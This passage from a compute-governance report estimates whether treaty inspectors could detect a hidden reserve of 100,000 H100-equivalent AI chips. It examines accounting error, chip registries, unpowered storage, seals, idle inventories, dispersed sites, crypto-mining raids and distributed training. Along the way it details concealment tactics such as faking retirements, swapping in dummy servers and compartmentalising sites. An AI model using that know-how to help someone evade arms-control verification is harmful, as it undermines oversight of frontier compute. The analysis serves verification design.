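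A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate raises the alarm when the difference is more than 1.64 standard errors above zero. If somebody has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, this will happen about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if there were no hidden reserve.

To detect the reserve 95 percent of the time, the expected difference has to lie another 1.64 standard errors above the line, or 3.29 in all:

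Largest tolerable standard error = 100,000 ÷ 3.29 ≈ 30,400 H100-equivalents

30,400 ÷ 20,200,000 ≈ 0.15 percent

The analyst's estimate of the world's stock of AI chips would have to be off by less than the number of chips in Google's first building in Omaha. For a stock of 33 million H100-equivalents, the tolerable error falls to 0.09 percent. With a 5 percent error in the end-2025 total, the test could reliably detect a reserve only if it held at least about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave together had at the time.

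Even a 5 percent error may be optimistic. Epoch AI says that most of the 90 percent intervals for its estimates span a factor of about two, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 21 percent for a single chip model in a single quarter. Errors partly cancel when an analyst adds up many estimates, and 16 equal and independent ones would bring the error down to about 5 percent. But if all 16 use the same mistaken price, the error from that price does not cancel.

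Epoch AI's corrections give a better idea of the real error. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data, Epoch AI discovered in April 2026 that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, ten times the reserve. Its sales data needed larger changes. The *Changelog* (2026) for that database shows that Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to figures disclosed by Amazon. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 percent.

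The sales figure and the declarations also have to cover the same date. In the worked example, Nvidia sold 6.1 million H100-equivalents in nine months, or about 22,000 a day. If the sales figure ran to 31 December and the declarations described holdings on 26 December, the five-day gap would create a difference about the size of the reserve. Nvidia also books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may still have to build the chips into servers. The sales figure would therefore include chips that no final owner could yet declare.

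### The balance for one country

The reserve is easier to detect when the total is smaller. If the estimate of 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China had a standard error of 5 percent, or 56,000, the reserve would equal 1.8 standard errors, and the test would detect it 56 percent of the time. Detecting it 95 percent of the time would require a standard error of 2.7 percent, which is difficult but possible if the exporters cooperate and domestic output is small.

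But the 1.12 million excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents. If the analyst treats that estimate's 90 percent interval as symmetrical, the standard error is about 400,000. This is several times the standard error for legal and domestic supply, so most of the uncertainty in the balance comes from the smuggling estimate.

| Balance | Standard error (H100-equivalents) | Chance of detecting the reserve | Error needed for 95 percent |
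|---|---|---|---|
| World, 20.2 million | 1,010,000 | 6% | 0.15% |
| China without smuggling, 1.12 million | 56,000 | 56% | 2.7% |
| China with smuggling, 1.78 million | 400,000 | 8% | 1.7% |

If China declared only the chips it had obtained legally or made itself, the 660,000 smuggled chips alone would be a hidden stock. Even then, the test would detect hidden chips only about half the time.

Two ChinaTalk analysts independently estimated China's computing capacity in companion articles, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Zakaria added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and the chips that Chinese users can reach abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He was confident in this figure only to within an order of magnitude. Nick Corvino started from demand, estimating that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its training and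 everyday AI services. He then assumed that 20 percent of the whole stock is working at any moment, which also gives about 2.8 million.

The agreement is less impressive than it seems because Corvino allowed for anything from 10 to 30 percent. His method gives 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. Each percentage point changes the result by 186,000 H100-equivalents on average, nearly twice the reserve. Corvino also gives Zakaria's result as 2.7 million, while Zakaria himself gives 2.8 million, a rounding difference as large as the reserve.

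Zakaria's total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A treaty balance would have to leave these out if the owner declares them, or the same chips would appear in two countries' accounts.

### Counting serial numbers

Inspectors could avoid most of these errors by counting chips instead of estimating them. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight treaty proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. They recommend tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site, with a presumption against any transfer outside the system.

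The manufacturer would first give inspectors the serial number, shipping date and first customer of every chip. Server makers would add which chips went into each server and who bought it. Each party would then declare its holdings by serial number and address, and report exports and retirements the same way. Inspectors would cross every chip the parties had declared or reported off the manufacturer's list. They could then question the last known holder of each remaining chip.

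A registry wouldn't need to be perfect. If clerks got one entry in 1,000 wrong, about 20,000 out of 20 million would fail to match. The test would still work with that many errors, and inspectors could correct most of them by checking the paperwork. If an average price were wrong, inspectors would have no such list of cases to check.

Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, so its records would remove the largest errors in the supply figure. It is less sure who ended up with them. In its annual filing for the year to January 2026, Nvidia says it estimates its revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. The server makers' lists would therefore matter as much as Nvidia's own.

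Google designs its own TPUs and, until 2026, kept all of them, so a list from Google would only repeat its declaration. Inspectors could instead ask for records from Broadcom, the American company that arranges the chips' manufacture and sells them to Google. Huawei's chips are harder to check because Huawei, a Chinese company, both designs and sells them, and a growing share of them is also made in China.

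Inspectors would also have to read serial numbers from the chips themselves, because the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly moved stickers from real servers to dummies. Each H100 has a unique built-in cryptographic key, so an inspector can confirm a working chip's identity electronically.

### Chips that a registry would miss

Epoch AI's data go back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Manufacturers probably have sales records for earlier chips, but the buyers may have gone out of business or resold the chips, which may have changed hands several times. Nvidia's leading chip at the time was the A100, which counts as about 0.32 H100s, so the reserve would need about 317,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 148,000 A100s in February and March 2022 alone, so old chips could supply the whole reserve, although they would need far more electricity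 than new ones for the same work.

Secret production would also escape the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a hidden factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because the plants are so large and complex. A known factory that underreports its output seems more likely. Suppose a Chinese plant packages a million Huawei 910Cs and reports that 80 percent of them work, when the true figure is 90 percent. The 100,000 unreported working chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, would leave the plant as rejects. If the plant assigned serial numbers only after the final test, these chips would never receive one. Inspectors could reduce the problem by numbering the dies while still on the wafer and by comparing reported output with purchases of memory and other parts.

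A party could also hide chips that are already in the registry by falsely reporting them as scrapped. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retirements from its totals because it expects them to have little effect on such a fast-growing stock, but they could easily matter for a single party. AI chips probably last three to six years, so a party with 2 million H100-equivalents might retire 400,000 a year. It could build the reserve by faking a quarter of one year's retirements, or one in 20 retirements over five years.

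Spot checks before destruction wouldn't expose an owner who keeps chips reported as scrapped, because the owner still has all of them. If inspectors asked to see 50 chips due for scrapping, the owner could produce all 50, let the inspectors watch their destruction, and keep the rest. A safer rule is to count a chip as retired only when inspectors have seen it destroyed. For 400,000 H100s a year, that means destroying about 140 eight-chip servers a day, which a few industrial shredding sites could handle.

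The owner might still destroy a dead chip in place of a working one. Inspectors can't confirm a dead chip's identity electronically, so they would have to rely on its markings, which the owner could forge. But to hide 100,000 chips this way, the owner would need 100,000 dead chips that weren't already in the registry.

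## Chips stored without power

A party that wants a reserve as insurance doesn't have to run it. Three steps lead to the claim that boxed chips are invisible to searches for electricity and heat:

1. Operating signatures exist only while chips draw power.
2. Chips in storage draw none.
3. Searches for power use and waste heat therefore can't find them.

The first premise holds for power draw and heat but only partly for cooling equipment. A plain warehouse has no chillers, generators or substation, but if an owner installs the servers in a finished data centre and leaves them off, that equipment is still visible from above. A site with all of it and no load would be odd enough to investigate.

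The second premise depends on whether the servers are plugged in. Nvidia's eight-chip server has a small management controller that can run while the rest of the machine is off. If standby power is 100 watts per server, the reserve's 12,500 servers would draw 1.25 MW, about 1 percent of their load during training. Unplugged servers draw nothing from the mains. If the owner took each one out for an hour's test every year, one or two would be running at a time, drawing about 15 kW, less than a small supermarket uses.

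A power or heat search would flag a warehouse of chips that have never run no more often than any other warehouse. If the owner used the chips before storing them, older records may reveal them, because a 110 MW drop in a site's load shortly before the parties declared their holdings would raise questions about where the machines went. An owner who planned ahead would avoid this by leaving the chips in their boxes from the start.

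### How much space the reserve needs

The reserve's 12,500 servers weigh about 1,630 tonnes without packaging and 2,130 tonnes with it, based on the packaged weight of 170 kg per server in the datasheet from Nvidia (2024). Each server measures 356 by 482 by 897 millimetres, or 0.154 cubic metres, so together they take up 1,925 cubic metres.

The number of trucks depends on how the servers are packed. If each boxed server sits on its own 1.2 by 0.8 metre pallet and the pallets are stacked in two layers, a long trailer carries 66 servers. If the owner unpacks the servers and puts six on a larger pallet, a trailer carries 26 pallets, or 156 servers. The warehouse figures below assume racking four levels high, with half the floor left for aisles.

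| What the owner stores | Weight | Truckloads | Warehouse floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 servers in their original boxes | 2,130 tonnes | 190 | 6,000 m² |
| The same servers, six to a pallet | 1,630 tonnes plus padding | 80 | 1,250 m² |
| 12,500 bare boards with eight chips each | 300 tonnes plus padding | 20 | 600 m² |
| 556 racks of newer GB300 chips | 950 tonnes | 40 | 1,700 m² |

The third row uses the 24 kg that Nvidia gives for a board with eight H100s and assumes 0.1 cubic metres per padded box. Bare boards take up less space, but they can't run without processors, fans and power supplies, which the owner would have to store too or buy later.

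The fourth row covers a more recently acquired reserve. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, so 556 racks give the same capacity. The weight assumes 1.7 tonnes per crated rack, and the floor area assumes 1.5 square metres per rack in a single layer. Racks are awkward to move, but they arrive with their internal network installed. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, a rack can need up to 142 kW, so all 556 would draw up to 79 MW once running.

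A compact H100 server listed in Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* weighs about 90 kg and takes up 0.092 cubic metres. If each server holds eight chips, 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, which would weigh about 1,125 tonnes and take up about 1,150 cubic metres.

Even in its original boxes, the reserve would need less than a third of the 20,000 square metres it would occupy as a working data centre. Underground storage also becomes practical because there is no heat to remove. The unpacked servers would fill about 100 metres of a tunnel five metres wide and four metres high if packed solid, or 200 metres with half the space left free.

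### What a warehouse still gives away

A stored reserve leaves some visible traces, but ordinary warehouses leave nearly all of the same ones. If the owner spread 190 truckloads over a year, fewer than one would arrive each working day, while a busy distribution centre receives dozens. The pattern of traffic might be more distinctive than the volume, because goods would come in and almost nothing would leave. But archives, emergency stockpiles and military depots have the same pattern, and an analyst would need months of frequent images to establish it.

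Guards and fences are also weak evidence, since warehouses for medicines, tobacco and duty-free goods have them. Humidity control is common wherever people store paper, drugs or electronics. Nvidia specifies a relative humidity of 20 to 80 percent for running the server, and an owner might keep stored machines within similar limits. If dehumidifiers and lighting used 10 watts per square metre, the 6,000 square metre warehouse would draw 60 kW. Storing the machines in sealed bags with a drying agent would reduce that load.

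Insurance could reveal more. The servers cost about $3.5 billion, so a premium of 0.2 percent would be $7 million a year. An insurer covering servers worth that much would want to know what was in the building and might send a surveyor. A lender who accepted the servers as collateral would ask similar questions. But a government can carry the risk itself, and a company may prefer to go uninsured.

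Even in combination, these traces narrow a search only slightly. Suppose a country has 100,000 warehouses, and 2,000 of them (2 percent) have guards, climate control and few outgoing shipments. Inspectors who visited ten a week would need nearly four years to see all 2,000, and the owner could move the chips in the meantime.

People are a better source of evidence. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Storing chips takes fewer accomplices than running them. If each person who knows had an independent 1 percent chance of talking each year (an invented figure), 20 people would have a 55 percent chance of keeping the secret for three years. For 200 people, as a working data centre might need, the chance would be 0.2 percent. A government would choose its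 20 people carefully, and could reduce the number who know by telling the guards that the crates contain radio equipment.

The remaining evidence is the original purchase. Careful storage can't change the fact that the chips were bought, but they may have moved several times since the sales records listed their address.

### Why a silent chip can't show where it is

Some proposals would have chips report their location. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers around the world send signals to a chip and measure how long it takes to respond. The chip's built-in key proves which chip is responding. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area.

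A chip that is switched off doesn't respond to remote checks. The lack of response could equally mean that the chip is in storage, in transit, broken or unplugged from the network. Inspectors could treat every long lack of response as suspicious, but this would also have flagged the 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents awaiting first use at the end of 2025, or 40 to 80 for each one in the reserve.

The method also works only on chips that have the feature. Scher and Thiergart would build it into new chips or add a second processor beside existing ones, but inspectors can add a processor only to chips they have already found. Chips that left the factory before the rule would never check in, and without a registry nobody would notice they were missing. Scher and Thiergart also warn that somebody who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. Another machine could then keep checking in for a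 chip stored in a crate.

An agreement could require owners to power up declared stored chips periodically. Running each of 12,500 servers for ten minutes a month would draw an average of only 29 kW. Labour is the bigger obstacle, because workers would have to unpack and connect about 600 servers every working day.

### Seals and counts in declared stores

Inspectors can avoid that work by using seals, which are closures with a unique mark that break or visibly change when somebody opens them. Nuclear inspectors use seals so that they don't have to measure the same material again at every visit. For stored chips, inspectors would first count the servers and switch on a random sample to test them, since dummy servers can pass a visual check. They would then lock the servers in shipping containers and seal the doors. At 120 servers per container, the reserve would fill about 104 containers,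 and two inspectors could check every seal in a day.

Without seals, inspectors have to recount the servers on every visit. If an owner had replaced 125 of 12,500 servers with dummies, inspectors would need to test about 295 chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. The 125 missing servers would hold 1,000 H100s, far more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

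Tags help find a particular server in a large store, but an owner can move a tag to another machine unless it tears when peeled off. Scher and Thiergart also propose security cameras to show whether declared chips leave a site. Cameras can record between visits, when an owner might open a container through its wall or floor and leave the seal intact.

If every legitimate store has seals, an unsealed store is a violation as soon as somebody finds it, and inspectors don't have to prove what the owner meant to do with the chips. These measures don't help inspectors find an undeclared warehouse, however.

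### Chips waiting for electricity

A company with more chips than it can power is the most troublesome look-alike for a hidden stock. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that a company without power might end up with chips in inventory, then added, "In fact, that is my problem today." Tom's Hardware and Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) both quote this passage. Nadella said he lacked "warm shells", meaning data-centre buildings ready for equipment. He gave no number of chips, so Microsoft's idle stock could have been a few thousand or a few hundred thousand.

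Internal emails that Business Insider obtained in October 2026 describe a process called Early Rack Receipt, through which Amazon takes ownership of finished racks before their destination is ready. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion more each month, and kept some of them in intermediate warehouses. At $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, the August deliveries alone would be 255,000 to 284,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the reserve.

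The emails describe expected deliveries, though, and IBTimes UK notes that they don't establish that all the racks are idle. Amazon called the practice "best business practice" and said it had systems for tracking the equipment. It also denied lacking an overall deployment plan, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026).

Infobae also reports a much larger estimate by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, who thinks $200–300 billion of chips could be in storage or without power across the industry. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so his range equals between two and three and a half quarters of sales, compared with the one- to two-quarter lag that Epoch AI assumes. Even one quarter's sales would be far larger than the reserve, so it matters little to inspectors which estimate is right.

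Some chips may sit idle because they lack buyers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. The owner of a reserve could therefore claim to be waiting for a customer as well as for a building.

The excuse of waiting for power can last for years. Fortune (2025) reports that a three-year wait for electricity is typical in most of the United States, and that Dominion, the utility in northern Virginia, said some large data centres could wait as long as seven. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data-centre developers will face a 32 GW power shortfall through 2028. That much power would run more than 200 reserves of H100s.

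Inspectors can test the claim that stored chips are waiting for power. An honest company should be able to name the site each rack is meant for and show a grid application or lease for it, and the racks should eventually arrive there. A party hiding a reserve could produce a real application for a real site, but it would have to explain why the same chips were still in storage after the site opened.

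### What storage costs the owner

Idle chips lose value as newer ones arrive. Matching the reserve's capacity with Blackwell chips at $40,000 each would cost $1.6 billion, 36 percent less than its H100s cost, and the newer chips would need less electricity. Businesses try to avoid this loss. Wccftech reports, for example, that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella didn't want to buy too much of any one generation of Nvidia's chips.

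Storing older chips also means giving up the rent they could still earn. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and The Information reports that rental rates have since been under pressure. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the reserve's owner would forgo about $1.75 billion a year in rent, before electricity and other running costs. Interest at 5 percent on $3.5 billion of servers would add $175 million a year.

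These sums would deter most companies but not a government that regards the reserve as a strategic asset. Market value is also the wrong measure for an agreement that limits training by the number of operations, because an H100 performs as many operations a second in 2029 as it did in 2023. Chips usually become obsolete because faster ones replace them, so if the agreement also restricts new chips, the reserve keeps more of its advantage.

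Physical ageing is a smaller obstacle to storing chips than Epoch AI's lifespan figure of three to six years suggests. That figure is for chips in service, and boxed chips avoid the heating and cooling that strain solder joints. Other parts, such as capacitors, batteries and fan bearings, do age in storage, and nobody appears to have published failure rates for AI servers after long storage. If 2 percent failed each year, about 90,000 of the 100,000 H100s would still work after five years, and the time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations would rise from about 6.9 hours to 7.7.

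The three years of hardware and software support that come with Nvidia's server could also expire while it is in storage. The owner could save the firmware, drivers and other software at the time of purchase and use them at an isolated site, where missing security updates matter less. Repairs are harder, since a request to the manufacturer for a replacement part would normally include a serial number. A careful owner would store spare parts or take them from broken servers. Newer AI software may not run on the old drivers, but a state with good engineers could adapt it.

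### When the owner switches the chips on

A sound but incomplete reply to these concerns is that a stored reserve does no computing. To use it, the owner has to find more than 100 MW of power, enough cooling and usually a fast network, and the reserve then has every operating signature of a data centre. An owner who starts with an empty field also faces years of visible construction.

The warning time falls from years to weeks if the site already exists. The owner could use a declared data centre with spare capacity, or a cryptocurrency mine that already has the power connection, although liquid-cooled chips would need extra plumbing. Moving the reserve takes as few as 80 truckloads. If unpacking, mounting and connecting a server takes four hours of work, a crew of 200 working ten-hour days would finish in 25 days. Testing and fixing faults could easily double that to 50 days.

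Once the chips are running, the time left to detect them depends on how much training the owner wants to do. The table again assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak rate and that Landsat provides 15 clear images a year. It also assumes that all the chips work on one job.

| Training run | Operations | Duration | Clear Landsat images expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's limit | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 0.01 |
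| Estimated for DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 28 hours | 0.05 |
| Ten times the limit | 10²⁵ | 3 days | 0.1 |
| One hundred times the limit | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 1.2 |

Scher and colleagues estimate the size of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The reserve could repeat a run of that size between consecutive Landsat passes. Higher-resolution commercial satellites and power meters could detect it sooner, but only if someone was already monitoring the right site.

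Detection helps only if inspectors can act on it in time:

Time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < installation time + training time

If installation takes 25 days and the training run takes seven hours, the owner needs just over 25 days in total. Inspectors who notice the deliveries on the tenth day then have about 15 days to enter the building and stop the work. A right to carry out challenge inspections within a week would be fast enough, but a delay like the 17 months between the first official visit to Megaspeed and its addition to the Entity List would be far too long. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the total rises to about 54 days. Inspectors might stop that run partway, though the owner would keep the partly trained model.

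The reply also holds only if the owner wants to avoid being caught. If the agreement is already collapsing, the owner can switch the chips on openly, and detection brings no penalty. The reserve's value then depends on what happened to the declared chips. If the parties kept them under seal, every party can restart its own, and a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add only 5 percent to a declared stock of 2 million. If the agreement required the parties to destroy them, the hidden reserve could be the largest working cluster left.

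## Chips spread across many small sites

An owner who wants to use hidden chips, rather than just store them, has to plug them in somewhere. Dividing them among many small sites makes each site less conspicuous but leaves more sites for inspectors to find.

### The reserve as 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 sites

The table divides the reserve's load during training, about 110 MW, equally among the sites. Most of its entries for cooling equipment and look-alikes come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

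| Sites | H100-equivalents per site | Load per site | Likely cooling equipment | Ordinary places that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 110 MW | Rows of cooling towers, or about 100 large chillers | Declared data centres, cryptocurrency mines, chip factories |
| 10 | 10,000 | 11 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Data centres, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
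| 100 | 1,000 | 1.1 MW | One or two air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 1,000 | 100 | 110 kW | Two to six indoor cooling units with condensers outside | Shops, offices and other businesses with ordinary air conditioning |

The total load would probably rise as the owner split the chips among more sites. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, reports that cooling and other supporting equipment takes 10 to 40 percent of a data centre's power, typically with a larger share at small sites. At 40 percent, the reserve would need about 160 MW in total.

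### How detection weakens as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each search method works as sites get smaller. They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to disguise them, mainly because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use central chillers like those that serve 19 percent of American commercial floor space. One hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings, or roughly 2.5 million, have packaged air-conditioning units similar to the container's.

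Other methods become ineffective at about the same sizes. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail, but the photographs still show only its exterior. A 100 kW load would not stand out among the millions of customers of American utilities. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining the methods, because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill. Sensors that pick up noise and vibration from fans and compressors have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are impractical for searching a whole country.

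All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if they are actively concealed. Their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster is about a million chips, the number they expect to remain untraced after a thorough search of ownership records. That is ten times the size of the reserve, so the limit doesn't rule the reserve out.

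The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, Clymer's test of an image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and say the test shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not how small a site could be and still be found. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

### How many data centres a search must sort through

The table breaks down Pilz and Heim's estimates of the world's data centres by power capacity, with 70 percent confidence intervals.

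| Capacity | Data centres worldwide |
|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110 to 225 |
| 10 to 100 MW | 225 to 1,100 |
| All above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The count of sites above 100 MW is the most reliable, because it adds up sites that large technology companies had reported and was checked against the industry's total power use. The estimates for small sites vary much more. One commercial directory listed about 2,200 data centres that rent space to customers, and another listed more than 8,500. If such data centres make up 40 percent of the total, these figures imply about 5,500 and 21,000 data centres of all types.

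Pilz and Heim expect even these figures to miss many small company-owned sites and many in China. Their counts also date from 2023, before much of the AI building boom. But a search of one country would have fewer candidates. Pilz and Heim estimate that roughly a fifth of the world's data centres are in China, or 2,000 to 6,000 of those above 0.1 MW.

### More sites to find, and more false alarms

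Suppose a search has a 2 percent chance of finding each of the owner's 100 sites. If the chances are independent, the search will probably find at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent

Splitting the reserve helps the owner only if each site becomes much harder to find. The chance that at least one site is found is about 80 percent whether the owner has one site with an 80 percent chance of discovery, 10 sites at 15 percent each, 100 at 1.6 percent each, or 1,000 at 0.16 percent each. Ten undisguised sites may be the owner's worst choice, since each would still be large enough to recognise in satellite images. Even if each had only a 50 percent chance of discovery, the chance of all ten escaping would be about 1 in 1,000.

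The 87 percent figure does not account for false alarms. If the search screens 30,000 data centres and wrongly flags 1 percent of those outside the reserve, it will produce about 300 false leads. On average it will also flag two of the owner's 100 sites, so any one flagged site has less than a 1 percent chance of belonging to the reserve. Inspectors would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site only if they visited every flagged site.

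Inspecting many small sites could take a long time. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, 300 visits would take almost 17 years. To finish sooner, inspectors looking for AI chips would need far more staff or better leads.

Random visits would also work well against a divided reserve. If all 100 sites were among the 30,000 data centres, 300 random visits would find at least one of them 63 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a single site. But the owner can choose buildings that nobody lists as data centres. If 1,000 sites of 100 chips each were scattered among 2.5 million ordinary American buildings, 300 random visits would find at least one only 11 percent of the time.

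### When the chances are not independent

The 87 percent figure is wrong if all the sites use the same disguise. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the disguise defeats the search completely, and that otherwise the search has a 4 percent chance of finding each site. The average chance per site is still 2 percent, but the chance of finding at least one of the 100 sites falls to 49 percent. Adding more sites could not raise that chance above 50 percent.

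Once inspectors find one site, they may be able to trace others through shared staff and paperwork, such as a technician's phone, a lease or an equipment invoice. The owner can limit how many sites one discovery exposes by dividing them into groups with separate staff and shell companies. If 100,000 H100-equivalents were split evenly among ten such groups, one discovery might expose 10,000 and leave 90,000 hidden.

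The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so finding one site of 1,000 would still prove a violation. However, inspectors would not know whether they had found the whole reserve or 1 percent of it.

### What covert cryptocurrency mines reveal

Illegal Bitcoin mines provide evidence of how people find small computing sites. China had more cryptocurrency mining than any other country until its government banned it in 2021. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) describes how many miners then moved abroad and several Southeast Asian countries welcomed them.

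China has a powerful government, but its ban on mining seems to have left a large covert industry in place, at least for some months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimated the location of mining from internet addresses, put China's share of the world total at zero in July and August 2021 and at about a fifth in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so many had probably kept working and disguised their addresses. Those disguises also make the estimates unreliable.

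Malaysia has better records of what its authorities found. Mining is legal there, but many miners steal electricity by connecting their machines ahead of the meter. Tenaga Nasional, the national utility, told parliament that it had detected 13,827 suspected illegal sites, according to DW. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* puts the losses between 2020 and August 2025 at no less than 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion).

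Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). If each machine drew about 3 kW, the average raid removed a load of 75 kW, about as much as 70 H100s with their cooling. Most of these sites were therefore probably smaller than those in the last row of the table above, yet the authorities found thousands of them. Together, the seized machines would have drawn about 230 MW, twice as much as the reserve.

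Malaysian authorities searched for illegal Bitcoin miners mainly from close range. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that look for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, and police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Neighbours have also reported strange bird calls, which were recordings miners played to cover the noise of their machines. Miners respond by installing heat shields and moving between empty buildings. The utility keeps a database of suspect owners and tenants, according to The Block.

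A case in the state of Johor shows how quickly small sites can be detected. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that police and the utility found machines in three houses and a shop after about a month of operation. Each building would have had a load of about 53 kW. The police arrested two suspected outside technicians and a man they believe managed all four sites.

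The number of sites they missed is harder to establish. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports the minister's estimate that illegal mining still costs the utility 700 million ringgit a year. The Johor machines each cost the utility about 950 ringgit a month. If that is typical, about 61,000 machines are running on stolen power at any time, with a combined load of around 180 MW.

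Malaysia seized about 17,000 machines a year, so a crude estimate of a machine's chance of seizure would be roughly 28 percent a year. If the 700 million ringgit covers only the sites that inspectors found, many more machines are running and the true rate is lower. But even at 1 percent a year, inspectors would find about ten sites a year if the reserve were split among 1,000.

Hidden AI chips would probably be detected at a lower rate than the miners were, mainly because the miners were stealing electricity. Theft gives a utility a reason to search the street where power is being lost, but the owner of a hidden reserve can pay every bill. The remaining clue is a steady load, which many ordinary businesses also have. A large mine can also operate for years without drawing much attention. Miners moved into ElementX, a nearly empty Malaysian shopping mall, in early 2022 and had gone by early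 2025, but only after a TikTok video of the machines went viral, according to The Star.

Finding the machines often didn't lead investigators to the people responsible for them. Malaysia made 629 arrests in the same period as its 3,049 raids, or about one for every five raids. But investigators can sometimes uncover several sites at once. Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent* reports that Thai investigators broke up three large networks in 2025 and seized more than 6,390 machines. It also reports that one operation found about 1,900 machines in several warehouses.

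### Training one model at many sites

Mining machines can work independently, so their owner loses little by scattering them. Chips that train one model have to exchange results, so developers normally put them in one place. Newer methods reduce the need to keep them together. In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), each site starts with a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After a set number of steps, the sites send each other compressed summaries of their changes, average them, and continue from the combined result.

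Robi Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), modelled how much AI training an owner could do with chips spread across many small sites. He assumed that no site had more than 16 H100-equivalents, that each site had a 100 megabit-per-second internet connection, and that training could last about two years. The table gives some of the cheapest arrangements his model found.

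| Training operations, after losses from dispersal | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column is lower for the larger runs because a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model. The owner has to either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split the model across sites and lose some accuracy when the sites exchange intermediate results.

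The reserve would fill 6,250 sites of 16 chips each. At the efficiency in the last row, these sites would take about a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the resulting model would be only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at a single site. The reserve could finish that smaller run in about six days if all its chips were together. Spreading the chips this thinly would therefore give inspectors many more months to find them. Larger sites would reduce the penalty, so 100 sites of 1,000 chips should perform considerably better.

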